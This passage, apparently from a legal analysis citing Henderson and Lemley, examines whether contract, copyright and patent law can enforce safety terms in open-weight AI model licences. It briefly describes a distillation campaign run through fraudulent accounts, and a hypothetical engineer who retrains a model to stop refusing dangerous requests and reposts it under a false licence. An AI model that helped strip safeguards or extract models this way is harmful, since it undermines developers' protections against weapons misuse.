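Without copyright, a developer has to show that the user agreed to a contract because, as Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." American courts usually accept a click on an "I agree" button as proof of agreement, and Meta requires one before a download from its official site. But people often upload copies of models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to the developer's terms.

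A court might also refuse to enforce the contract. Federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that would in effect create a private copyright, and appeals courts disagree about when this rule applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court reasoned that copyright law almost never overrides a contract, because a contract binds only the people who make it. In 2022 another court threw out a claim against Google by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Google had displayed the transcriptions against the site's terms, but Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying.

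Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid customers to build competing models to be the least enforceable under this rule. They think a specific ban on a harmful use is more likely to be enforceable, because it restricts what the user does with the model rather than who may copy it. By this reasoning, a clearly worded ban on weapons work would be one of the most enforceable terms in a licence, but only against people who had accepted the licence.

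Developers have rarely tried to enforce the safety conditions in their licences. In 2023 Meta asked websites to remove unofficial copies of its first LLaMA model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests. As of the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued anyone for breaking its responsible-use terms. People had used open image generators to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, which the licences forbade. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that made such pictures, using consumer protection law.

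Companies that keep their weights private can enforce their terms by closing accounts, but developers of open weights have no accounts to close. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to train their own models on the answers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect such breaches.

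Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain AI systems to include a licence term that makes licensees preserve a hidden label in the content the systems generate. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence term will have much effect on open models. But the duty to stop comes from the statute, so it should not depend on whether anyone owns the weights. A legislature could support a licence term against weapons work in the same way, although forbidding the work directly would be simpler.

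### Patents as a firmer basis

A patent would solve some of these problems. It binds people who never accepted any terms, so someone who got a model third-hand would infringe by running it without permission. Patent rights also come from federal law, so the preemption rule for state contract claims would not apply. A developer could license its patented method for every purpose except weapons work, much as the Broad Institute excludes gene drives from its CRISPR licences. The Stable Diffusion licence includes a patent grant that is subject to its other terms, and a developer with a suitable patent could use similar wording.

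Few developers have a patent that could back such conditions. The patent would have to cover something that everyone who runs the model must do, and it would have to survive the *Alice* test. The owner would find violations even harder to detect than ordinary patent infringement, because they would depend on the user's purpose, and the model performs the same calculations whether a student is revising chemistry or someone is designing a nerve agent.

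The *Lexmark* rule, which ends a patent owner's control over an item once it is sold, may also cover free downloads, because a federal appeals court has applied the same principle to items given away. But in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who bought patented soybeans could not grow new ones from them without permission. A court might treat model downloads the same way, since each one creates a new copy.

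Using patents to enforce safety conditions would make a model considerably less open, and the conditions would also bind programmers who built a similar model independently. Open-source projects that require an unrestricted patent grant couldn't accept code on these terms. The developer could reduce these problems by promising never to sue except over a short list of weapons uses. That pledge would be clearer than OpenAI's, but the model still wouldn't be open source.

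Licence conditions could also hinder safety research. Henderson and Lemley point out that Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to circumvent its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. If a patent licence banned all weapons work, an American laboratory testing whether a model could help design a pathogen might infringe the patent, because the research exemption is so narrow. The developer could allow defensive research, but a weapons laboratory might then claim that its work was defensive.

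### A model reposted abroad

Suppose a Californian company publishes a model under a RAIL licence that bans weapons work. An engineer in Texas clicks "I agree", downloads the weights and retrains the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The engineer then deletes the ban and posts the altered model on a website in another country under the MIT licence. A weapons designer there downloads it, and so does an American cloud company that rents it to customers.

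| Whom the company could sue | For what | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Breach of contract | An order to delete the post, and perhaps small damages |
| The foreign website | Copyright infringement, if that country protects weights | Removal of one copy |
| The weapons designer | Patent infringement, if the company has a patent there | Little, unless the designer is easy to find and obeys the court |
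| The American cloud company | Infringement of a US patent, if the company has one | Payment, or an order to stop offering the model |

The claim against the engineer is the strongest, because the engineer accepted the terms and broke the duty to pass them on. But the company gave the model away, so it would have trouble proving it lost money, and a court can't recall the copies other people have made. If the engineer had used a false name or lived abroad, the company might not be able to collect anything.

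The website and the weapons designer never agreed to the licence, and the designer may have believed that the MIT licence was genuine. In practice the designer has to worry about the criminal law of the country where the work takes place, which applies whatever the licence says. A designer who works for that country's government may not be breaking any such law. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from military institutions, described a military tool they had built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta said its terms did not allow this, but it had few ways to stop them.

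The cloud company is the easiest target because it has a known address and wants to stay in business. Without a patent, the Californian company has no obvious claim against it. The Californian company could send a letter saying that the MIT licence is false, and a cautious cloud company might withdraw the model to avoid a dispute.

A licence would also give the developer little protection against its own government. Section 1498 limits copyright owners, like patent owners, to compensation for government use. If an American defence contractor downloaded the reposted model and used it for weapons work authorised by the government, the Californian company could not use copyright or patent law to stop the work.
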